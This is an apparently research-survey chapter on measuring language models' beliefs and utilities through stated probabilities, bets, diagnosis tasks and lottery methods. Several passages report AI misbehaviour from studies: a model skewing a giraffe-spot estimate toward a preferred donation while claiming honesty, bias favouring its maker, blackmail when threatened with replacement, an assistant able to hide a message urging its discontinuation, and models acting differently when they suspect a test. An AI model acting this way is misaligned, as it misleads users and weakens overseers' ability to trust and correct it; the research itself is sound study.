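In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models information about a coin in several forms, including a sequence of flips, a rate reported by a source, and an instruction to assume a certain probability. They then compared each model's prediction for the next flip in the sequence with its answer to a question about the coin, such as how many heads to expect in the next hundred flips. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising the reported rate by ten percentage points raised the predicted chance of heads by only about a tenth of a point. When this model and two others of similar size answered questions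 about the coin, the same increase in a reported or instructed rate raised their estimates by five to ten points. Gupta and colleagues' models may therefore have taken in more of the stated odds than their next-word probabilities showed.

Counting a model's guesses is also an unreliable way to measure its beliefs. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes models that could not produce two answers in requested proportions, even by the tenth decision in a single reply. And an agent that believes a coin lands heads 70% of the time has good reason to guess heads every time.

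Li and colleagues' main concern was how firmly a model holds the probability it reports. Suppose two agents both say that a coin has a 75% chance of heads. One treats this as a known chance and the other treats it as a report, worth as much as 54 observed flips. They now see 16 new flips, of which only four are heads. The first agent still says 75%. The second combines the old evidence with the new:

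(54 × 0.75 + 4) / (54 + 16) ≈ 0.64

An experimenter can therefore distinguish a known chance from testimony by adding evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. When Li and colleagues did this, the result depended on the question. Under one question, the reported rate for a coin worked as a known chance, and no amount of evidence moved the answer away from it. Under another, which an ideal reasoner would have answered in the same way, the same rate worked as testimony and carried as much weight as 54 flips.

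Writing out their reasoning made the models more consistent. Without it, different models gave 64 flips the weight of 20 to 53 flips when shown them as a sequence, and of 9 to 151 flips when shown a summary of the counts. Once the models had written out the counts in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 for both forms.

A standard gamble usually gives no further evidence after stating the odds, so an agent that would readily revise the stated probability will make the same choice as one that would not. The difference matters if a prompt states the odds and then describes the event in detail. A model told that Rivera has a 70% chance of winning might rely on that figure much less after reading a paragraph about her disastrous debate.

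### How deeply does a model believe a prompt?

Stated probabilities are one kind of claim that a prompt can contain. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how well models come to believe false claims in general. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To make prompting as effective as possible, they had another model write 20 convincing prompts for each claim and used the one that worked best. They compared this with training on 40,000 artificial documents in which the claim was true.

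Both methods worked well while nobody challenged the claim. A model that "knew" cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would use that temperature when writing software for a smart oven, or when estimating how much bakeries spend maintaining their equipment. The main exceptions were the most obviously false claims.

The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the claim. They told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the trained ones mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

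A model that only supposed what the prompt said would behave this way, because it would stop supposing when told to answer "according to what you actually believe". But a shallow belief may be enough for a standard gamble, which requires only that the stated probability guides the choice. By that standard, the results are encouraging for ordinary claims and discouraging for absurd ones. One would expect the same pattern if models had read and rejected the odds about promotion. However, Slocum and colleagues tested facts, and a model may treat a stated probability differently.

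Evidence from the models' internal representations is mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the prompted falsehoods as true and the real facts those falsehoods replaced as false. Sturgeon and colleagues had found much smaller changes when they told a model to be Charles Darwin, perhaps because a detailed description of a false world gives a model more information than a role does. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to find any pattern separating implanted falsehoods from true statements. This probe could still identify the prompted falsehoods, but it missed the most plausible of those implanted by training. Slocum and colleagues add that a model can represent two statements differently without disbelieving either.

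### Estimates that lean towards what a model wants

In Anscombe and Aumann's method, the agent's credence that the horse will win doesn't depend on what the ticket pays. But Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that language models' estimates can depend on what is at stake.

In one of their tests, a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes as part of a bet. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates when the two causes switched sides. In one example, an answer below 40 million from Claude Opus 4.6 would trigger the good donation. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model went through estimates of 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million before it settled on 36 million. The reasoning also included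 assertions that the answer was honest.

A model's values can also affect the probabilities it gives. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its maker, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own maker. Betley and colleagues point out that this may be because GPT models place less value on their maker, not because their values don't affect their estimates.

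A model's own beliefs matter most in implicit lotteries, where it has to supply every probability itself. If it is more confident of the outcomes it likes, a researcher who divides by its probability estimates to calculate utilities will be using numbers that partly reflect the preferences she is trying to measure. The same bias could also affect stated odds that a model only partly trusts. Suppose an agent gives a stated 50% a weight of 0.8 and its own estimate a weight of 0.2, and its own estimate is 70% for outcomes it likes and 30% for outcomes it dislikes. It will treat the stated 50% as 54% for the outcomes it likes and 46% for those it dislikes. A researcher who assumes it uses 50% for both would then overestimate how much it likes the good outcomes and underestimate how much it dislikes the bad ones.

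### When a model suspects a test

A model may also doubt that a scenario is real. This doubt distorts its measured utilities only if the model thinks a tester would favour some options over others, as the formula for doubt about the whole scenario implies.

Most research on this subject concerns what models do, especially whether they misbehave. Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment found that models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated settings when threatened with replacement, which raises the question of whether they believed the threat was real. Bose cites earlier work in which reasoning models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised that a prompt was unreal. But this change in behaviour doesn't require a change in utilities, because an agent that hates hurting people has less reason to refuse if it thinks there is nobody to hurt.

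*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of 11 simulated situations and collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models. In one situation, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. One of the features was whether such misbehavior would achieve its purpose. An agent that cared only about the outcome should have misbehaved far less often when misbehaving would accomplish nothing, but this feature had only a small effect.

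Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But they acknowledge that they don't know whether the models believed the action would work, and that the prompts often conveyed this more subtly than they conveyed the threats. The same difficulty arises with hard work and promotion. A model that ignores what a prompt implies about consequences may doubt it, may have missed it, or may care about the act itself.

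They also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read consistently, recent Claude models did so most often. In the Claude 4.5 family, a conflict between the AI's goals and those of the people around it changed the odds of such a remark by a factor of two at most, which would take a rate of 33% to 50%. Less dramatic features, such as whether anyone would review the AI's actions, mattered about as much. So an experimenter who changes one detail of a scenario may also change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

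The same could happen between questions in a forced-choice experiment. One of Mazeika and colleagues' sample prompts asks a model to choose between saving OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from permanent deletion and "You save a child from terminal illness." A model could easily take this for a test of its values. It might then pick the answer a tester would seem to reward, even if it preferred the other. If questions about AI make a model more likely to suspect a test than questions about kayaks do, the distortion will be larger for some outcomes than for others.

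Bose's study gives more direct evidence on choices with stated odds. It used a well-known problem about an outbreak threatening 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same two programmes by how many people will die. People tend to pick the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

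When the prompt presented this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B nearly always picked the certain programme, both in the version about lives saved and in the version about deaths. When the prompt named the psychological effect under study, the model still did so 99.4% of the time in the version about lives saved, but only 37.5% of the time in the version about deaths. An observer who assigns utility 1 to saving everyone and 0 to saving nobody would infer that saving 200 people has a utility above one third if the model chooses the certain programme, and below one third if it chooses the gamble. So in the version about deaths, naming the effect moved the inferred utility from above one third to below it in most answers, although the stated odds were the same.

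The gap between the two versions was even larger in an invented scenario, at 79 percentage points instead of 62, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook result. It may have been acting out what a subject in such an experiment is supposed to do. Bose found a clearer example when scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Without a label, gpt-oss-120B never went along with them. When the prompt labeled the task a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, it went along 83% of the time, and some replies gave the correct length before switching to the group's answer. Two Llama models hardly responded to the label.

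The experiment with the two programmes used only one model and one scenario of each kind, and telling a model which effect is under study gives it a much stronger hint than most prompts do. The label may also have worked as an instruction, without making the model take the scenario less seriously. But for a researcher who wants to measure utilities, a model that acts out the choices expected of a subject is as much of a problem as one that doesn't believe the scenario.

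Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions in the middle of long records of software work to make the setting less like a survey. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated with those from the plain questions and barely drifted as the researchers revealed more of the record. This is good evidence that the surrounding text doesn't determine the answers. It is weaker evidence about whether suspicion of being tested affects them, since a question about saving a child in the middle of a bug report probably looks at least as much like a test as one asked on its own.

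A more direct check would be to let a model reason before each choice, then estimate one set of utilities from the replies that mention a test and another from those that don't. If the two sets differed, the observer would still need to confirm that both came from the same pairs of outcomes, because some pairs are more likely than others to prompt a mention of a test.

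## Does giving a model a probability change only its belief?

When an observer writes "a 70% chance" into a prompt, she wants the number to set the model's credence without changing its utilities. If the number also changes how the model weighs the outcomes, the utilities she recovers hold only for choices with stated odds. She then can't take Anscombe and Aumann's second step, which uses those utilities to interpret choices in which the model relies on its own beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a side effect in medical diagnosis.

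### Inferring costs from diagnoses

The researchers had GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout read short descriptions of patients and decide whether each had a certain condition. The study covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the other two used probability models designed by a clinician.

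A model could say yes, say no or defer. The researchers assumed that it acted as if each kind of mistake had a fixed cost, and that deferring had a fixed cost too. If p is the model's credence that the patient has the condition, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Cost if the patient has the condition | Cost if not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | c_FP (false positive) | (1 − p) × c_FP |
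| No | c_FN (false negative) | 0 | p × c_FN |
| Defer | c_D | c_D | c_D |

Costs are just utilities with the sign reversed. Suppose a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 4, and ignore deferral for now. Saying yes has an expected cost of 1 − p and saying no has an expected cost of 4p. These are equal at p = 0.2, so a model that minimises expected cost says yes above 20% and no below it. In general the threshold is

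c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

An observer can also work backwards. If a model switches from no to yes at 20%, its cost ratio must be 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Now suppose the model can also defer, with a loss of 0.3. It defers when p is between 7.5% and 70%, because in that range the expected loss from saying no, 4p, and the expected loss from saying yes, 1 − p, are both above 0.3. If the loss from deferring were more than 0.8, the model would never defer, because the expected loss of the better diagnosis is never higher than 0.8.

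A new probability can change a model's decision without changing its utilities. This model would defer on a patient at 50%, but say yes if it learned that the probability was 90%. An observer has evidence that the utilities changed only if no single set of utilities fits the decisions made before and after the new probability.

Real decisions are noisy, so the researchers fitted a *logit model*, in which cheaper options are more likely but not certain:

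P(decision) = e^(−its expected cost) / (sum of e^(−expected cost) over all three decisions)

At p = 0.5, the model in the example would defer 50% of the time, answer yes 41% and answer no 9%. If all three costs were ten times larger, it would defer 88% of the time. The overall size of the costs therefore reflects how consistent the choices are, and only the ratios between costs show the model's relative preferences. Yamin and colleagues report two of these ratios, c_FN/c_FP and c_D/c_FP.

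### Telling a model its own estimate

The researchers needed the model's credences to estimate costs, so they asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. They then asked for the decisions again with a probability added to the prompt. This was the model's own estimate from the separate conversation in one version and a reference probability in another. The reference probability came from either the frequency of the medical condition among similar patients or the clinician's model.

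The condition that gives the model its own estimate is a clever control. If a model already acts on a credence of 0.4, telling it that the probability is 0.4 should change nothing. This holds even if the model only partly trusts the stated probability, because any weighted average of 0.4 and 0.4 is 0.4.

But the recovered cost ratios changed substantially with either number. Models made more diagnoses and deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly relative to a mistake. Their decisions also fitted a single set of costs better. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the cheapest option under the fitted costs, averaged over the four tasks:

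| | No probability | Own estimate stated | Reference probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

An exception to the averages was GPT-5 Minimal on the diabetes task, where the figure fell from 98.6% to 72.0% with its own estimate and to 83.0% with the reference probability.

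The researchers also asked the models directly what the three costs should be. Compared with the costs that fitted their decisions, the models' answers often exaggerated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive. The costs they gave for each task as a whole matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions, depending on the model.

### Predicting what a prompt will do

If belief and utility are separate parts of a model's decisions, an observer should be able to predict the effect of a prompt that targets one of them by changing that part in a simulation. Yamin and colleagues tried this using several benchmark sets of costs. They used each set to score a model's decisions before and after a prompt, given which patients really had the condition. They measured the prompt's actual benefit as the percentage fall in total cost, then calculated the same percentage for a simulated agent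 that always chose the option with the lowest expected cost given its beliefs and costs.

| What the prompt supplied | What changed in the simulation | Correlation with the actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark set of costs | Costs, to the benchmark | 0.56 |
| A benchmark set of costs | Costs, to those fitted after the prompt | 0.91 |
| The reference probability | Beliefs only | −0.26 |
| The reference probability | Beliefs, and costs to those fitted after the prompt | 0.75 |

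Treating beliefs and costs as separate parts works fairly well for cost prompts. The models usually moved towards the requested costs, though some fell short, some went too far and a minority moved in the wrong direction. Accounting for the costs they actually reached raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.91, with beliefs held fixed throughout.

With the probability prompts, by contrast, the actual benefit tended to be slightly smaller where better beliefs alone should have helped most. The simulation's predictions became useful only when it changed the costs as well as the beliefs. The researchers conclude that stating a probability changes both the model's information and the effective preferences behind its choices.

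The simulations behind the correlations of 0.75 and 0.91 used costs fitted to the same decisions whose benefit they were predicting, so the correlations are less impressive than they look. They show that some set of costs summarises the new decisions reasonably well, but an observer could not have made these predictions in advance. The −0.26 figure does not have this problem, but it is not very precise because the comparison scores the same decisions repeatedly under different benchmarks.

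### Did the preferences really change?

At baseline, some models deferred on almost every patient. The fitted penalty for deferring was then close to zero, which helps explain why changing only the beliefs predicted so little. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.02 for deferring. The simulated agent defers whenever its credence is between 0.5% and 98%. Raising its credence from 40% to 90% doesn't change its decision, so the simulation predicts no benefit. If the real model answers yes when the prompt states 90%, and the patient has the condition, the prediction is wrong.

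The baseline costs are also hard to interpret when a model almost always defers. If a model always defers, its decisions perfectly match a deferral cost of zero, whatever the costs of the two kinds of mistake. GPT-5 Minimal seems to be an example on the diabetes task. Its baseline decisions matched the fitted costs 98.6% of the time but never matched the costs it had reported. Its consistency may therefore have fallen later only because it had started to make diagnoses.

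The model's reason for deferring matters too. The first question in the prompt was "Can you make a decision" about whether the patient was likely to have the condition, and the second was what the decision would be if the model had to make one. Answering no to the first question counted as deferring, but the prompt did not present deferral as an option with a penalty. A model might answer no because it lacks information, and yes once the prompt contains a probability, without any change in how heavily it weighs mistakes.

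The prompts printed in the study's appendix also differ in the sample answer that ends each one to show the format. The sample begins "Can decide: No" in the baseline prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that supply a probability or a set of costs. A model that leans towards the sample answer would defer more at baseline than in every other condition, even when the added probability was the model's own.

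Small changes in wording can greatly change how often models decline to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. The prompt told them to answer only if their probability of being right was above a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that models did not abstain more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose. Moon's results are indirect evidence about the diagnosis study because GPT-5 is more capable than the models Moon tested. Still, a deferral cost estimated from one wording might not apply to another.

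The high consistency after a stated probability may also have a simple explanation. The question is whether the patient is *likely* to have the condition, and a model can answer this from the number alone by saying yes above 50% and no below. Its decisions would perfectly fit an agent for whom the two mistakes were equally bad and deferring was more than half as bad as either. The observer would infer a precise set of utilities from a model that had not considered the harm of a missed diagnosis.

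Another possibility is that the models are ambiguity-averse. Such an agent might put a patient's probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.95 and judge each option by its worst case. If a wrong yes costs 1, a wrong no costs 4 and deferring costs 0.3, the agent defers, because saying yes could have an expected cost of 0.4. When the observer asks for one number, it answers 0.8. She then tells it that the probability is 0.8, and it treats this as a known chance. Saying yes now has an expected cost of 0.2, so it says yes. If the observer uses 0.8 to analyze both decisions, she will infer that deferring cost less than 0.2 before she stated the probability and more than 0.2 afterwards, although it cost 0.3 throughout.

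Deferring can also be a way to wait for more evidence. The prompt presents the probability as an existing estimate without giving its source, so a model might infer that somebody has already assessed the patient. Further tests would then seem less worthwhile, even if the stated probability matched the model's own estimate. The three costs cannot represent this effect, because the cost of deferral is the same for every patient.

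Some of the necessary data already exist, since the prompt made the models give a yes-or-no decision even when they deferred. Fitting c_FN/c_FP to those decisions, with and without a stated probability, would remove deferral from the comparison. The prompt's wording could still lead models to use 50% as the threshold, so a new experiment should ask them which action to take instead of what is likely.

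### Did the models act on the numbers they reported?

The recovered costs may also be wrong if a model's reported probability differs from the belief behind its decisions. Suppose a model has a cost ratio of 4, never defers, and reports twice the probability it acts on. It switches to yes when its credence reaches 0.2, which it reports as 0.4, so the observer calculates a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she then states the reported number in the prompt, and the model accepts it, the model switches at a stated 0.2 and she gets the correct ratio of 4. The calculated ratio changes because the model's belief changed, while its costs stayed the same.

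There is some evidence that reported probabilities are incomplete. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same tasks and models, tested whether a model's decisions contained information that its reported probability left out. If a report fully captures the belief behind a decision, anyone who knows the report should learn nothing more about the patient's condition from the decision. A statistical test rejected this prediction in all 16 combinations of model and task.

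The gaps were often small. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 High and 15.2% for Llama. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that, in the best models, a single reported probability achieves over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many answers. So reporting errors probably don't explain the whole change in GPT-5 High, though they could matter more for Llama.

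Yamin and colleagues ran several checks. When they added random noise that shifted the reported probabilities by about 10% on average, the median baseline cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Using the average of five reports instead of one changed the ratios by less than 2%. They also used probabilities that models had reported after reading the costs, and got broadly similar results, with the largest differences for Llama.

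These are good checks against random error, but they could miss a consistent bias. If a model always doubled its probabilities, averaging would not correct the error. And if a model nearly always defers, its fitted deferral cost will be near zero whatever credences the observer assigns to it, so some of the stability may come from the deferrals.

A further problem is that a model can reasonably give the reference probability only partial weight. Moon measured this weight by showing models one of their own answers to a factual question and stating the probability that it was correct. Versions of OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated figure when deciding whether to give the answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own confidence about as much weight as the stated figure. If the models in the diagnosis study also gave the reference probability only partial weight, part of the apparent change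 in costs after they read it reflected incomplete belief in that probability. This would not explain the change after they read their own estimates.

### Stated costs can change beliefs too

The separation can also fail in the other direction. For example, models' estimates of the number of spots on giraffes depended on the bet. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests for this by telling models that their probability estimates would be scored with a squared-error rule. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's estimates no more than repeating the original question did, but Llama's estimates changed substantially more.

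Explicit costs had a larger effect in the later diagnosis study. A model's estimates typically differed by about 0.1 when the researchers repeated the plain question, and by between 0.11 (GPT-5 High) and 0.22 (Llama) when they added a set of costs. For every model except Llama, the estimates made without costs also better summarized the information behind the model's decisions, so the researchers used those in their main analysis.

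A result for GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also supports asking for the probability separately. Confidence measured before the model was told what threshold to use for answering behaved like an independent input that the model compared with that threshold. But confidence measured while the model was under that instruction reflected its decision to answer or abstain.

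In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found larger shifts in six small models tested on cases from 20 datasets. When the models answered without reasoning, introducing payoffs moved their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would produce. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. The researchers then trained the models on examples that kept the original estimate and chose the best action for the stated payoffs. This reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12, including on subjects absent from the training examples.

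Models can therefore learn to separate beliefs from utilities, at least when someone else supplies the utilities. But the training teaches a model to apply the utilities in the prompt, so it doesn't help an observer find out what the model would have preferred on its own.

### Which utilities are the model's?

The costs recovered without a stated probability may predict how a model acts when a user gives it no odds, and those recovered with one may predict how it acts when someone else has already made the forecast. The second set is more consistent, but that doesn't show it is closer to what the model really values, because a model that only compared the stated probability with 50% would be just as consistent.

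Even without stated probabilities, a model may not have one fixed set of costs. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, on 1,248 descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. The models decided only whether to send each patient to an emergency department, so heavy deferral could not distort the results. When the prompt didn't mention costs, the recovered ratio of false negatives to false positives varied with the model and with how much reasoning the researchers allowed. An observer would have to decide which reasoning setting showed the model's own priorities.

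Many of these models could also adopt other priorities on request. For example, a model told that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral should use a threshold of 1/(1 + 10), or one in eleven. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed such instructions closely over most of the range. The Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough. The researchers did not give these newer models probabilities for the patients, so it is unknown whether that would change their recovered costs, as it did for the older models.

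It is also debatable whether decisions about a hypothetical patient reveal preferences at all. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that choices in hypothetical cases do not, and had 20 models carry out tasks the models had chosen. Yet they count the diagnosis study as evidence about revealed preferences, and describe the coherence it found as moderate. One defence is that giving a diagnosis is itself the task, so the model isn't just imagining a choice. But the consequences of a mistake are still hypothetical, because no patient is affected by the answer.

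A researcher could look inside a model for a pattern that tracks preferences between diagnosing and deferring, like the one for tasks in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, and check whether the pattern changes when the prompt states the model's own estimate. If it does, the researcher would still have to rule out that it changed because the decision became easier.

A researcher could also test for stable utilities using behaviour alone. She could fit one set of utilities for mistakes to decisions made with and without stated probabilities, and add a separate penalty for making a diagnosis when the odds are unknown. If this predicted new decisions in both conditions as well as two separate sets of utilities did, she would not need to assume that stating a probability had changed the model's utilities.

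## Can a model's own credences be recovered in the second step?

In Anscombe and Aumann's second step, the observer knows the agent's utilities and infers the agent's credences from its choices between bets on a horse race. For a language model, the race can be any question whose odds the prompt doesn't give, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Helzner developed the closest statistical counterpart of the whole method for language models. He describes its link with the 1963 theorem as conceptual, because he estimates utilities and credences from noisy choices instead of deriving them from axioms.

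### A statistical version of the two steps

To allow for noisy answers, Helzner uses the *softmax* rule, a version of the logit model from the diagnosis study:

P(option r) = e^(α·V(r)) / (sum of e^(α·V(j)) over every option j on offer)

Here V(r) is the option's expected utility and α is the agent's *sensitivity*. An agent with α = 0 picks at random, and a higher α makes it pick the best option more reliably. If staying at home has utility 0 and a weekend in Rome has utility 1, an agent with α = 1 picks Rome 73% of the time, and one with α = 5 picks it 99% of the time. The worst outcome always has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, because otherwise doubling every utility and halving α would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

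The choices come in two blocks. In the first, the agent chooses between options with unknown odds. Each option has a list of features, and a set of weights turns those features into the agent's credences in the possible outcomes. An option's expected utility depends on both these credences and the utilities, so a change in one can offset a change in the other, as in the bet on Rome.

In the second block, every option is a lottery with given odds, so only α and the utilities affect the agent's choices, not its credences about the world. This block corresponds to Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel.

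### How many lotteries are enough?

To find the utilities of K outcomes, the observer needs at least K lotteries that differ in enough directions. She also has to compare them, directly or through a chain of other lotteries. Helzner proves that the choice probabilities then determine both α and all the utilities.

Take three outcomes, with home at 0, Rome at 1 and Paris at an unknown u. The observer offers these options in pairs:

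- A: home for certain
- B: an even chance of Rome or home
- C: Paris for certain

Suppose the agent picks B over A 88% of the time and C over B 69% of the time. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds of picking one option over another is α times the difference in their expected utilities. So

ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.0 = α(0.5 − 0)

ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.8 = α(u − 0.5)

The first equation gives α = 4, and the second then gives u = 0.7. The observer did not have to find a point of indifference, as she would in a standard gamble. She can test the result with a fourth option, such as a quarter chance of Rome, which the agent should pick over home about 73% of the time.

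Three lotteries are not always enough. Suppose she replaces A with D, a half chance of Paris, a quarter chance of Rome and a quarter chance of home. D is an equal mixture of B and C, so every comparison depends only on α(u − 0.5). An agent with α = 4 and u = 0.7 would make the same choices as one with α = 8 and u = 0.6. Helzner used 15 lotteries in his simulations with three outcomes and checked that the lotteries differed in both of the necessary directions.

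The proof requires the agent to believe the stated odds fully. If the agent only partly trusts them, the effect depends on which options it doubts. In the standard gamble, the observer got 0.75 for Paris instead of 0.7 because the agent fully believed the offer of Paris for certain and discounted only the gamble. If the agent discounts every option on the menu in the same way, the observer recovers the right utilities but the wrong α. An agent with α = 4 that gives the stated odds a weight of 0.8 will seem to have α = 3.2. In the second step, the observer will then divide by 3.2 instead of 4, so a gap of 0.4 between two credences will look like a gap of 0.5.

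### Why known utilities may not settle the credences

Suppose the observer has found that u = 0.7 for Paris, and that an option with unknown odds has an expected utility of 0.35 for the agent. The agent might give Rome a probability of 0.35 and home a probability of 0.65. Or it might rule out Rome and give Paris and home a probability of 0.5 each, since 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With three or more outcomes, a single expected utility doesn't determine the agent's credences.

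Anscombe and Aumann avoided this problem by letting the observer decide what a ticket yields in each state. If a ticket sends the agent to Rome when the horse wins and leaves the agent at home when it loses, its value depends on only one unknown credence. Helzner's options are more like real decisions, in which an observer can't choose the consequences so freely.

The features can help, because the same weights apply to every option. For example, a weight linking age to diabetes affects the model's credences about every patient. But the observer still needs at least as many independent differences in expected utility as there are unknown weights. K outcomes and D features give (K − 1) × D unknown weights, while R options give at most R − 1 independent differences.

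| Design | Outcomes | Features | Options | Unknown weights | Independent differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| Insurance claims | 3 | 32 | 30 | 64 | 29 |
| Urns | 4 | 32 | 30 | 96 | 29 |

The small simulated design had enough differences to determine the weights in principle, and Helzner confirmed this numerically for all 20 sets of weights he tried. But 25 or 50 choices gave only rough estimates. The weights couldn't be determined in the two designs he used with real language models, and asking more questions about the same 30 options wouldn't have helped.

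A lottery and an option with unknown odds also never appear on the same menu in either block, so the first block shows only the differences between the values of its options. An observer might learn that the agent's credence in one horse is 0.2 higher than its credence in another, without learning whether the credences are 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.7 and 0.5.

Mixed menus would fix this by letting the agent choose between a ticket that pays Rome if the horse wins and a chance p of Rome. The log odds of choosing the ticket are then α(P − p), where P is the agent's credence that the horse will win. The agent chooses each option half the time when p = P, so this p is the matching chance. With two-prize tickets, the softmax rule on these menus gives a noisy version of Anscombe and Aumann's second step, and the observer can find P without any features.

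Mixed menus would also make the method less dependent on another assumption, that α is the same in both blocks. The diagnosis study by Yamin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because most models' decisions fitted a single set of costs much better once the prompt stated a probability. Suppose a model has α = 40 for lotteries and α = 10 for options with unknown odds. An observer who uses 40 for both will infer a gap of 0.1 between two credences that differ by 0.4. Helzner acknowledges that the assumption is substantive and suggests estimating a separate α for each block.

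### What the lotteries added in practice

Helzner tested the method on simulated agents whose utilities and credences he knew. In each of 100 rounds, he drew a new agent, simulated its choices and estimated its parameters from them. He compared the estimates from 50 choices with unknown odds to those from 25 such choices plus 25 choices between lotteries. Replacing half of the choices with choices between lotteries narrowed the 90% intervals for the utilities by only about 0.8%, and the average error did not detectably change.

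The lotteries didn't help estimate α either. Doubling the number of choices with unknown odds from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by about 27%, while replacing half of the 50 with lotteries produced no detectable improvement. He concludes that a parameter can be identifiable in theory and still be very hard to estimate from a realistic amount of data.

This result is less discouraging for language models than it looks, because the simulated agents were very inconsistent. Their median α was 1, so a typical agent would pick the worst outcome over the best 27% of the time. The most informative choice is between Paris for certain and a gamble that is almost exactly as good. After 25 such choices, the standard error of the utility of Paris is about 0.4/α. For α = 1 this is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even ideal lotteries would have revealed very little about that utility. For α = 50 it is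 less than 0.01.

A consistent agent is harder to measure for a different reason. With α = 50, it picks Paris more than 99% of the time over a gamble worth 0.1 less, so most comparisons show only which option is better. The observer has to search for gambles close to the point of indifference, as in a standard gamble. Helzner did not choose his lotteries to measure utilities efficiently. For future work, he suggests comparing a middle outcome with an even chance of the best and the worst, which is a standard gamble with the chance fixed at one half.

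He then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. In one task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation, and the possible outcomes were that neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved investigation. In the other, they chose between gambles that paid between $0 and $3 and were based on urns, some with known contents and some with unknown contents. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is.

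Both applications left out the lottery block, so neither carried out Anscombe and Aumann's first step. The model wrote an assessment of each gamble, and the features came from a numerical summary of that text, so even the known contents of an urn did not enter the calculation as given odds. These experiments therefore could not separate the models' credences from their utilities.

Helzner designed the tasks to measure α instead, and they partly succeeded. GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest in the urn task, and it also fell in the insurance claims task. The results for Claude were too uncertain to show whether temperature had an effect. Helzner warns against using α to rank models by how rational they are, because it depends on the task, the features and the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility.

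### Models that avoid unknown odds

Mixed menus introduce a problem that separate blocks avoid. A matching chance equals a credence only if the agent treats unknown odds like known ones. Dembo and colleagues note that many experiments following Ellsberg's two-urn argument have found that people often do not.

Tak and colleagues gave a version of Ellsberg's choice to several small open models, including two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls. The other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix of red and black. The model won a prize, such as $30, if a red ball came out of the urn it chose. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The instruction-trained version of Olmo3-7B appeared indifferent between the urns, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the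 options.

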